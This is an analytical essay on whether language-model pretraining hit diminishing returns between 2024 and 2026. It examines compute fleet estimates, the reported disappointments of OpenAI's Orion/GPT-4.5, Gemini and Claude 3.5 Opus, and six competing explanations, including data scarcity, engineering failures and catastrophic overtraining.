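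Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a similar answer. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses 48 times as much compute as GPT-4's did, so it would need about 400,000 H100s for the same length of time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that it would take at least 200,000 and probably more. He also gave a figure of 800,000 for a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

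By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, so the run would have occupied about half of them for three months. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

Later figures allow the same calculation for other years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total computing power. The table shows what share of that fleet a 90-day run at 40% of peak speed would have needed.

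| Date | OpenAI's fleet (H100-equivalents) | Run of ten times GPT-4 | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 103,000 | 66% | 312% |
| End of 2024 | 386,000 | 17% | 83% |
| End of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 4% | 18% |

At the end of 2023, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken OpenAI's entire fleet more than nine months. A year later, the company could have done it only by more or less shutting down ChatGPT for a few months. By the end of 2025, the run would have taken less than a fifth of the fleet. OpenAI was then using about half its compute for research and training, and the run would have needed more than a third of that. This was feasible, but still a large share for a company that gave about a tenth of its research compute to final runs in 2024.

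These percentages are optimistic in that they treat the fleet as if it were in one place. According to Transformer, people thought in 2025 that only xAI's Colossus in Memphis was large enough to handle such a run alone. Other companies would have had to link several data centers, which is less efficient.

Developers also cannot keep making training runs longer. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but that trend may end around 2027. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so if the run is long enough, a competitor who starts later with better ones will finish first.

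### Why the old pace could not continue

Each new GPT number represents a hundredfold increase in compute, so releasing one every two years requires compute to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years requires growth of about 4.6 times a year, which he thinks might be feasible.

Actual growth has been closer to the slower pace. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace the same increase would take 3.3 years. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate at which a hundredfold increase takes five years. One company can grow faster than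 chip sales by buying a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

A successor trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been due in early 2026, 2.9 years after GPT-4's release, so it was not overdue in 2024 or even when GPT-5 came out. People expected one sooner because they had got used to a faster pace, which was possible only while training runs were small compared with the supply of chips.

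Fivefold annual growth in compute is compatible with a long flat period because the trend describes the largest training runs, and the largest models were often not the best ones. From GPT-4 to Grok-3, the record for training compute grew 22-fold in 23 months, which is almost exactly fivefold a year. But it grew mostly in one jump at the end, after almost two years in which no known run had used more than about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. The models at the top of the benchmarks stayed near GPT-4's scale for longer. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

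### The forecast of no 10²⁷ run before 2027

In 2025, You predicted that the next pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not appear until 2027. Some people thought xAI had already completed one, but Transformer considered this dubious, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is half that size. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, which is consistent with the forecast.

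That is weak confirmation, because estimates for the newest models have become scarce. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable ones. It quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. If Greenblatt is right, the forecast was wrong by about a year. Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Mythos could easily be an exception.

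Hardware no longer ruled out a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 2026. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data center of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take under two and a half months. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about a week. *GPT 6*, a timeline on LifeArchitect.ai, quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman saying in March 2026 that the company was training a model at its first site in Abilene, Texas.

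A public forecasting question may not settle the matter either. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP of total training compute before June 2027. The answer depends on developers' statements, but a company could pass the threshold without announcing it, and the organizers would then have to rely on outside estimates as uncertain as Greenblatt's.

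### Flat results from flat inputs

GPT-4o's estimated training compute is 1.8 times GPT-4's. Under the Hoffmann exponent, that increase removes about 9% of the reducible loss, while a hundredfold increase would remove about half. The flat scores of 2023 and early 2024 are therefore about what we would expect if the scaling law still held and developers barely increased compute. They don't support the loss claim, but they also don't confirm that scaling still worked at larger sizes, because nobody had tried larger training runs.

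The reason training compute stayed flat also matters. A shortage of chips is enough to explain it in 2023, since a run with even ten times GPT-4's compute would have needed two thirds of OpenAI's chips. From 2025 the company had more choice. Epoch AI thinks it chose post-training because that gave larger gains for the money, which supports the cost claim only for pretraining. But a developer whose test runs had shown poor returns from size would also have stopped building larger models, so outsiders can't infer the reason from the flat compute.

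The best public evidence from this period comes from xAI, which did increase its training compute. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 139.1, 13 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that April, scored 137.5, and an updated DeepSeek-V3 from March scored 137.1. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that neither Grok 3 nor GPT-4.5 seemed qualitatively much better than models trained with far less compute. This counts somewhat against scaling, but xAI may have used worse training methods. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that the company had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

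OpenAI's plateau ended when it scaled up again. According to gw, the turning point was a new base model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham place the break in the company's loss trend at about the same time. The timing fits the view that progress had slowed because training runs had stopped getting larger. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, so better methods may have contributed as much as larger runs.

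## The reports of disappointing training runs, 2024 to 2025

While OpenAI's released models stayed close to GPT-4's scale, the company was training a much larger one, code-named Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5. In November and December 2024, news organizations reported that Orion had fallen short of expectations and that Google and Anthropic had similar problems. Nearly all of this information came from unnamed employees, who mostly gave impressions of the models rather than losses or benchmark scores.

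### Orion

The Information published the first report, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, on November 9, 2024. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes its main findings. In May, Altman had told OpenAI staff that Orion, then in training, would likely be significantly better than GPT-4. Employees who later used or tested Orion said it was better than its predecessors, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One employee said it might not outperform earlier models at coding, and one source thought it might cost more to run.

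Orion had reportedly matched GPT-4 early in its training. The figure usually quoted from The Information is 20% of the way through, though *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter summary from DeepLearning.AI, puts it at a quarter. A power law predicts only modest gains from the rest of the run. Going from a fifth of a run to the full run multiplies the compute by five, which removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss under the Hoffmann exponent. Starting from a quarter gives almost the same result.

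If Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, the increase was much smaller than the roughly 70-fold one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Employees would then have seen a smaller jump in capability even if the scaling law still held, so seeing one doesn't support the loss claim.

Bloomberg's story, four days later, is stronger evidence because it compared Orion with OpenAI's own expectations. The story, which NDTV also ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, cited two people familiar with the matter. They said that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September without reaching the performance it wanted. In late summer, Orion had done poorly on coding questions it hadn't trained on. The sources also considered it a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is a harsher verdict than The Information's, since GPT-3.5 was already well ahead of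 GPT-3. Two days before Bloomberg, Reuters had cited three sources on "delays and disappointing outcomes" at major labs. These reports may not be independent, because the same people could have talked to more than one outlet.

On December 20, Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that Orion was better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the expense of running it. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each costing about half a billion dollars in computing. Each time, new problems arose and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around the middle of 2024.

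This is the cost claim almost word for word. It is weaker evidence about the loss claim, because researchers can hope for more than a scaling law predicts.

OpenAI staff later confirmed that the training had been difficult. In a company podcast in the spring of 2025, quoted at length in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, team members recalled that the run had at one stage been projected to finish in about two years, until engineers fixed a series of faults. They had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one was large enough. One bug crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to dismiss. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* traces such failures to a fault in a basic summing function. Some of the "new problems" in the Journal's account were therefore probably engineering problems, which can delay a model without being evidence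 about the returns to scale.

### Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

Reports about Google were similar but less well sourced. The Verge had already reported that the upcoming Gemini 2.0 was missing internal targets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Bloomberg cited three people who said much the same. The Information, citing one employee, reported that Gemini was no longer improving at the previous year's rate. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "pleased with the progress".

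*Google Shifts AI Strategy Amid Gemini Performance Challenges* (Clarke, 2024) summarizes a detail in The Information's story that bears directly on the loss claim: Gemini was improving more slowly even though Google was using more data and more chips. If so, the input claim was false at Google, and returns had fallen. But nobody published how much Google had increased either input, so the slower improvement could have been what a scaling law predicted.

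Google's later models are evidence against a wall, because within about a year the company had overcome whatever slowed it in 2024. The Information found reactions to Gemini 2.0 Flash positive overall when Google released it in December 2024, but Flash was the small, cheap version and couldn't show whether the largest model had disappointed. Gemini 3 Pro, released a year later, was a better test. eMarketer's *Gemini 3 challenges OpenAI as ChatGPT traffic to publishers drops*, citing The Information, reported that the model showed real gains in pretraining, where OpenAI had struggled, and that Altman had warned staff to expect "rough vibes". Stephanie Palazzolo, one of the three reporters behind the original Orion story, judged Gemini 3 "well worth the wait and the hype", according to The Information.

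The Anthropic report concerned Claude 3.5 Opus, the planned successor to Claude 3 Opus, which was never released to the public. By October 2024, observers had noticed that parts of Anthropic's website no longer said the model was "coming soon". Two people told Bloomberg that its development had run into difficulties. One said that the trained model beat Claude 3 Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run.

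Anthropic said it removed the wording to show only models that were available and had benchmark results. Willison (2024) quoted that explanation the next day, along with Bloomberg's remark that Amodei still planned to release the model but would not commit to a date. Anthropic never released it, and the next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The cancellation makes Bloomberg's account more believable and best fits the claim about cost. It can't show whether the model performed worse than a scaling law predicted, because Anthropic published neither the model's scores nor a forecast of them.

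### GPT-4.5 on release

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and emphasized broader knowledge, fewer invented facts and a better feel for what users want. Altman warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". The system card, a safety document released the same day (OpenAI, 2025), said that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model". Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, that the company deleted that line hours later without explanation.

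OpenAI's own scores, in percent, compare the model with the smaller GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
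| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and on some by a wide margin. Its score in competition mathematics was almost four times as high. But o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and software repair, at a small fraction of the price. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. In METR's early testing, GPT-4.5 had a time horizon of around 30 minutes, between those of GPT-4o and o1, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long.

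OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. But in polls by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, most people preferred the writing of the latest GPT-4o, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. That analysis, by a researcher who had expected the effects of this round of scaling to be obvious, found no clear jump in measured capabilities. It described the change from GPT-4o as one from "great to really great", while Gary Marcus called the model "a nothing burger".

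GPT-4.5's price made its modest improvement look worse. The model cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. Interconnects pointed out that GPT-4 had also been very expensive at first, at $30 and $60 for its basic version. But in 2023 nobody sold a cheap model that was nearly as good. By 2025 OpenAI itself sold one, GPT-4o, so customers had to decide whether GPT-4.5 was enough of an improvement to justify paying 15 to 30 times as much.

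### Was GPT-4.5 on trend?

On the day GPT-4.5 launched, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the company projects each new model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected for the next order of magnitude. When Kantrowitz asked whether returns were tailing off, Chen answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He seems to have counted efficiency improvements as well as raw compute toward that order of magnitude.

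Members of the training team said much the same in the podcast. One of them said the defining features of the GPT models are that test loss falls predictably with scale and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. The team measured the loss mainly on OpenAI's internal code, which could not have been in the training data.

These statements are direct evidence against the loss claim, and figures that appeared in 2026 show a lower loss for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o. But unlike the Marin team, OpenAI did not publish a forecast before the run, so outsiders have to trust Chen's account.

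The best outside support comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which fitted a trend through Meta's Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. Starting instead from GPT-4 and assuming a fourfold efficiency gain each year gave very similar results. But as a commenter there pointed out, post-training had also improved since GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 could have landed on the line even if its extra pretraining had achieved little.

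The same analysis offers a plausible reason why an on-trend model felt like a letdown. Users compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, but they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. GPT-4.5 is 11.4 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but most users had already received part of that gain from the models released in between.

The argument that GPT-4.5 was off trend relies partly on what OpenAI had intended it to be. Two former employees told Kahn that the company originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, and renamed it when it failed to show an improvement across the board. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Chen instead said that OpenAI bases the name on compute, and moves up a whole number only for a hundredfold increase.

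Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have hoped that a training run ten times larger, helped by better methods, would improve the model enough to justify a whole-number version name, and then chosen a more modest name when it didn't. In that case, the model matched its scaling law but fell short of the company's hopes.

Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, puts more weight on the absence of GPT-5. OpenAI had billions of dollars, about two years to build it and pressure from eager competitors, so he takes its absence as a sign that scaling alone no longer worked. But OpenAI could not yet spare the chips for a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which is enough to explain why there was no such model.

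Smaller models soon caught up with GPT-4.5, which is harder for the proponents to explain. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 less than seven weeks later at a much lower price, and it scores only 0.1 points lower on the index. Neither is a reasoning model, so better methods could produce roughly the same gain over GPT-4 without the extra size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because GPT-4.5's training data stopped in October 2023 and it may have used older methods.

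GPT-4.5 probably came close to its forecast loss and improved its scores about as much as could reasonably be expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Press coverage often made this unclear. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns", but the returns had been diminishing from the start.

### The withdrawal from the API

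OpenAI's own decisions are the clearest evidence for the cost claim. On launch day, it was unsure whether to keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the service through which developers build on its models. On April 14, 2025, it gave developers three months' notice that it would remove the model. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement in *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025). According to Techzine, a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in key areas at a much lower cost, and that withdrawing GPT-4.5 would let the company prioritize future models.

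Some customers disagreed. In reply to the notice, one developer wrote that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in private benchmarks but was still far behind GPT-4.5. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported more protests in June. These are anecdotes from people who cared enough to complain, but they suggest that the larger model had strengths that the index doesn't capture. OpenAI, which was short of chips, had too few such customers to justify the computing power.

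### Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-5

Meta had a similar experience with Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family. The company previewed it in April 2025 while it was still in training, then postponed the release. In May, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but notes that it did not clearly outperform the best rival models on benchmarks. Worse data or methods could explain this result, as with xAI's Grok 3, so it is poor evidence about scaling itself.

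GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it did not test larger pretraining. Yet its name led many people to judge scaling by it. The launch went badly enough that an interview with Altman, listed in Gwern's *'AI economics' directory*, had "GPT-5 Launch Fiasco" in its title. Some complaints came from users who had lost a model they liked. GPT-4.5 disappeared from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, and one user wrote on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5 could not replace it for writing.

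How large GPT-5's improvement seemed depended on which model people had used before. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card presents the fast version as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning version as the successor to o3. The reasoning version scored about 21 points higher than GPT-4o on the capabilities index and about three points higher than o3. Many people who write about AI had already been using o3, which may have made the public verdict harsher.

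GPT-5's improvement was unexceptional for the time it took. It scores almost 24 points higher on the index than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier, an average gain of about 10 points a year. It scores three points higher than o3, which came out less than four months earlier. That is close to the same rate, although a difference that small is within the index's margin of error. The reception therefore supports the perception claim for some users but provides little evidence for or against the other four.

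Even so, an on-trend result can be a reason to expect slower progress. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from that period, Mowshowitz modestly pushed back his forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive, while agreeing that developments such as GPT-5 were on trend. Before the release, a forecaster had to allow some chance that GPT-5 would be a leap on the scale of GPT-4, and the release ruled that out.

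## Competing explanations for the smaller gains

In 2024 and 2025, large pretraining runs improved models less than developers had hoped, and most companies put off larger ones. There are six main explanations. Developers may have run short of good text, or large runs may have failed for engineering reasons. Companies may have preferred reinforcement learning because it gave better returns, or smaller models because they cost less to serve. Long pretraining may make models harder to tune afterwards. Finally, next-token prediction itself may have begun to yield smaller gains, which would mean the method was nearing its limit.

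### Good text ran short

In the Hoffmann formula, the data term stays constant once the amount of training data stops growing, however large the model becomes. With 15 trillion tokens, the term is about 0.08 nats.

Larger training runs need a great deal of text. According to reports cited in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4 trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Under the Hoffmann rule, a run with ten times GPT-4's compute needs about 41 trillion tokens, and one with a hundred times needs 130 trillion.

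A developer without that much text can repeat what it has. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a common model of what this achieves, in which the value of each repetition decays exponentially. If a developer has U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, they are worth this many fresh tokens:

D = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

If the fitted constant R\* is 15, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, so repeating the data is almost as good as having new data. Forty passes are equivalent to about 15 times as much fresh text, and more passes can never raise this above 16 times.

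Even the formula may overestimate the value of repeated data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The loss fell at first but later rose because the models overfitted, memorizing the text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. The formula doesn't predict this rise, and most overfitted runs were left out of the data used to fit it.

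Developers can also have a model write new training text, but this synthetic data mostly reflects what models already predict well. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* cites anonymous OpenAI employees who said synthetic data had made Orion too similar to earlier models. Google was also disappointed with synthetic data.

The best evidence for a data shortage comes from the people who trained GPT-4.5. In the podcast that Lockwood quotes, one of them said that OpenAI had been limited mostly by compute up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5 had become "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. The team expected to make up for this with a series of small improvements in data efficiency.

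A data shortage should have affected all the companies that rely on much the same web, but it did not. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining, while OpenAI kept using an old base model. Google may have data that others lack, but that is less likely to explain the gains at Anthropic and xAI.

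Researchers are also learning to get more out of a fixed stock of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a scaling law for training runs that spend extra compute on repeated, paraphrased or distilled text, and separates cases where compute, data or model size is the bottleneck. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies better regularization, meaning restrictions that discourage a model from memorizing its training text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) combines several models and retunes the training settings for each model size.

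If a shortage of new text caused the smaller gains, a model trained on new text should outperform one trained with equal compute on repeated text, and the gap should widen as compute grows.

### Large runs failed for engineering reasons

Training runs that use more chips have more breakdowns. If a chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a run on 25,000 chips has a failure every two hours, and a run on 100,000 chips has one every half hour. Engineers can replace a failed chip and restart from a saved copy, but this takes time. A fault that corrupts the arithmetic without stopping the run is worse, because the finished model may fall short of its scaling law and nobody will know why.

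OpenAI was close to its limits with GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in the podcast that the company could not have trained the model on exactly the same systems as GPT-4. For the next tenfold increase, he most wanted better fault tolerance, so a huge run could continue without operators constantly attending to it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis made the best-known claim of this kind. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI's last successful full-size pretraining run for a widely released frontier model was the one behind GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. OpenAI did complete a larger run after that, for GPT-4.5, though it withdrew the model from its API within months. People therefore overstate the claim when they say, as they often do, that OpenAI completed no larger run for two years. The period was also only 18 months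 when SemiAnalysis wrote, and it came close to two years only by the time of Spud, in March 2026. SemiAnalysis brought up OpenAI's troubles as a contrast in an article about the strengths of Google's chips.

Kourabi and Patel, also of SemiAnalysis, added in January 2026 that OpenAI had used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all its gains for 18 months had come from post-training. They wrote that OpenAI "has now fixed their pretraining problems" and predicted faster progress, but didn't identify the problems or the fix. Cotra and Denain place the break in OpenAI's loss trend in February, which supports that prediction.

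gw proposes a fuller account as the "null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI solved its pretraining problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. It then used the compute that had built up in the meantime to train several progressively larger models over five or six months. This fits Brockman's description of Spud and the usual estimate of three to four months for a very large run, if the runs overlapped. It remains an outsider's reconstruction, and gw doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

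GPT-4.5 doesn't fit this explanation well. If the run matched its forecast, as OpenAI's staff maintain, the faults made it late and expensive but didn't make the model worse. Engineering trouble would then explain why OpenAI had no larger successor in 2025, but not why users found GPT-4.5 only a little better than GPT-4o. Reports of trouble at Google and Anthropic in the same months also suggest a shared cause, although they are less well supported.

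If this explanation is right, failures should differ from company to company. Once a company repairs its systems, its next run should return to the old curve, even with the same data and compute.

### Reinforcement learning paid better for the moment

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, that diminishing returns are built in because a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training compute, so each further step needs a multiple of the compute. A pretraining run already occupies a whole data center for months, so the next step has to wait for a new data center, which takes years to build.

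Reasoning models could improve much faster because they were new. McGrew described an "overhang" of compute, data and efficiency improvements that developers had not yet applied to them. His example was the step from o1-preview to o3, which took about six months. The most interesting difference was o3's ability to use tools while it reasoned, which OpenAI had already wanted to add when it trained o1. McGrew expected such easy improvements to run out and progress in reasoning to slow. In a post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns".

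Epoch AI's illustrative budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training shows how strong the incentive was to scale post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost only $4 million and help at least as much. But Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million would grow to $200 million in eight months, and tripling post-training again would cost as much as tripling pretraining.

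Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning was as cheap a way to improve models as it seemed. *How well does RL scale* argues that most of its gains come from letting models think for longer, and that the improvement for answers of a fixed length is too small to drive AI progress. If that is right, companies saved on training partly by making every answer more expensive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* adds that AI companies heavily promoted the new reasoning abilities while playing down the end of an era of pretraining growth.

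McGrew and Ord both expected the returns on reinforcement learning to fall. McGrew thought developers would then go back to pretraining, whereas Ord expected less progress from compute overall because growth in pretraining had stalled too. OpenAI's falling pretraining loss in 2026 favors McGrew. But this argument explains only why companies put off larger runs, not why the ones they did carry out were disappointing.

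If McGrew is right, large pretraining runs should return once post-training costs about as much as pretraining, whether or not anyone has fixed a technical problem.

### Smaller models were cheaper to serve

A developer pays for a model's size every time someone uses it. Running a finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and later processes T tokens for customers therefore needs this much compute over its lifetime:

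6·N·D + 2·N·T

Compute-optimal training minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute later used to answer customers. A company with many customers uses less compute in total if it trains a smaller model for longer. By the Hoffmann formula, a model half the compute-optimal size reaches the same loss with 2.4 times the text and 21% more training compute. The smaller model needs half as much compute per token to answer customers, so it saves more than the extra training used once customers have used about 1.25 times as many tokens as the larger model would have trained on.

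Extra training text can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs almost 12 times the text and 2.9 times the training compute. A model a tenth of the optimal size would need nearly a million times the text.

Meta has trained small models on far more data than the Hoffmann study recommended, which was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Llama-2-7B was trained on 13 times that ratio. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 94 times the ratio. Larger products shrank as well. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates from prices and speeds that GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, but as good or better. Longer training alone could hardly have achieved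 that, so much of the gain must have come from better methods.

Serving costs explain why companies sold small models, but not why they didn't train large ones. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have distilled a large model, which means training a small model to imitate it, and then sold the small one. Epoch AI is therefore unsure how much serving costs mattered for GPT-5.

The incentive to favor smaller models can also reverse. A small reasoning model that generates many tokens may cost more per answer than a larger model that needs fewer. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* predicts that this will bring larger models back.

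If this explanation is right, companies have large in-house models that perform as their scaling laws predict, and the models they sell will grow when the hardware for serving them gets cheaper.

### Long pretraining made later tuning harder

A better base model does not always make a better product, though all the explanations so far depend on that assumption. Springer and colleagues found an exception, which they call catastrophic overtraining, in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They gave the same post-training to versions of the model from several stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After training to follow instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. It was roughly level with a version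 pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, the researchers pretrained much smaller models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so the model with noise also got better. Beyond some point, the damage grew faster, and the model with noise got worse. With more noise, this point came earlier. Fine-tuning the models on mathematics, code or question answering had a similar effect, as long as it changed the parameters enough. Fine-tuning that changes the parameters less does less harm, but the model also learns less from it.

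This effect is real, but it probably doesn't explain what went wrong with Orion. OLMo-1B's performance declined beyond about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 46 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time. If the ratio is what matters, flagship models are far below the level where OLMo-1B declined, though Llama-3-8B, at almost 1,900, is fairly close. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, which the newer models depend on.

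The harm from longer pretraining may be avoidable. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters, as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this reduction leaves the model in a "sharper" state, in which small changes to the parameters do more damage. Later tuning then makes the model forget more. If the reduction is the main cause, a different learning rate schedule might prevent much of the harm without shortening pretraining.

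To distinguish this explanation from the others, researchers could identically tune an earlier version and the final version of a model from the same training run. If the explanation is right, the earlier version should perform better, even though its pretraining loss is higher.

### Next-token prediction yields less at this scale

As a model improves, more of its remaining loss, or prediction error, comes from rare facts, difficult reasoning and pure chance, because it has already learned the common patterns in text. An ordinary scaling law already includes this effect. The sixth explanation is that returns fell faster than the law predicts, either because loss fell more slowly than predicted (the loss claim) or because each further drop in loss now adds less ability (the capability claim).

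The best evidence that scaling itself is yielding less is that OpenAI, xAI and Meta all trained models with far more compute than GPT-4, and none pulled clearly ahead. Lockwood called OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". According to Transformer, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet observers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It is somewhat unlikely that three companies each made a separate mistake.

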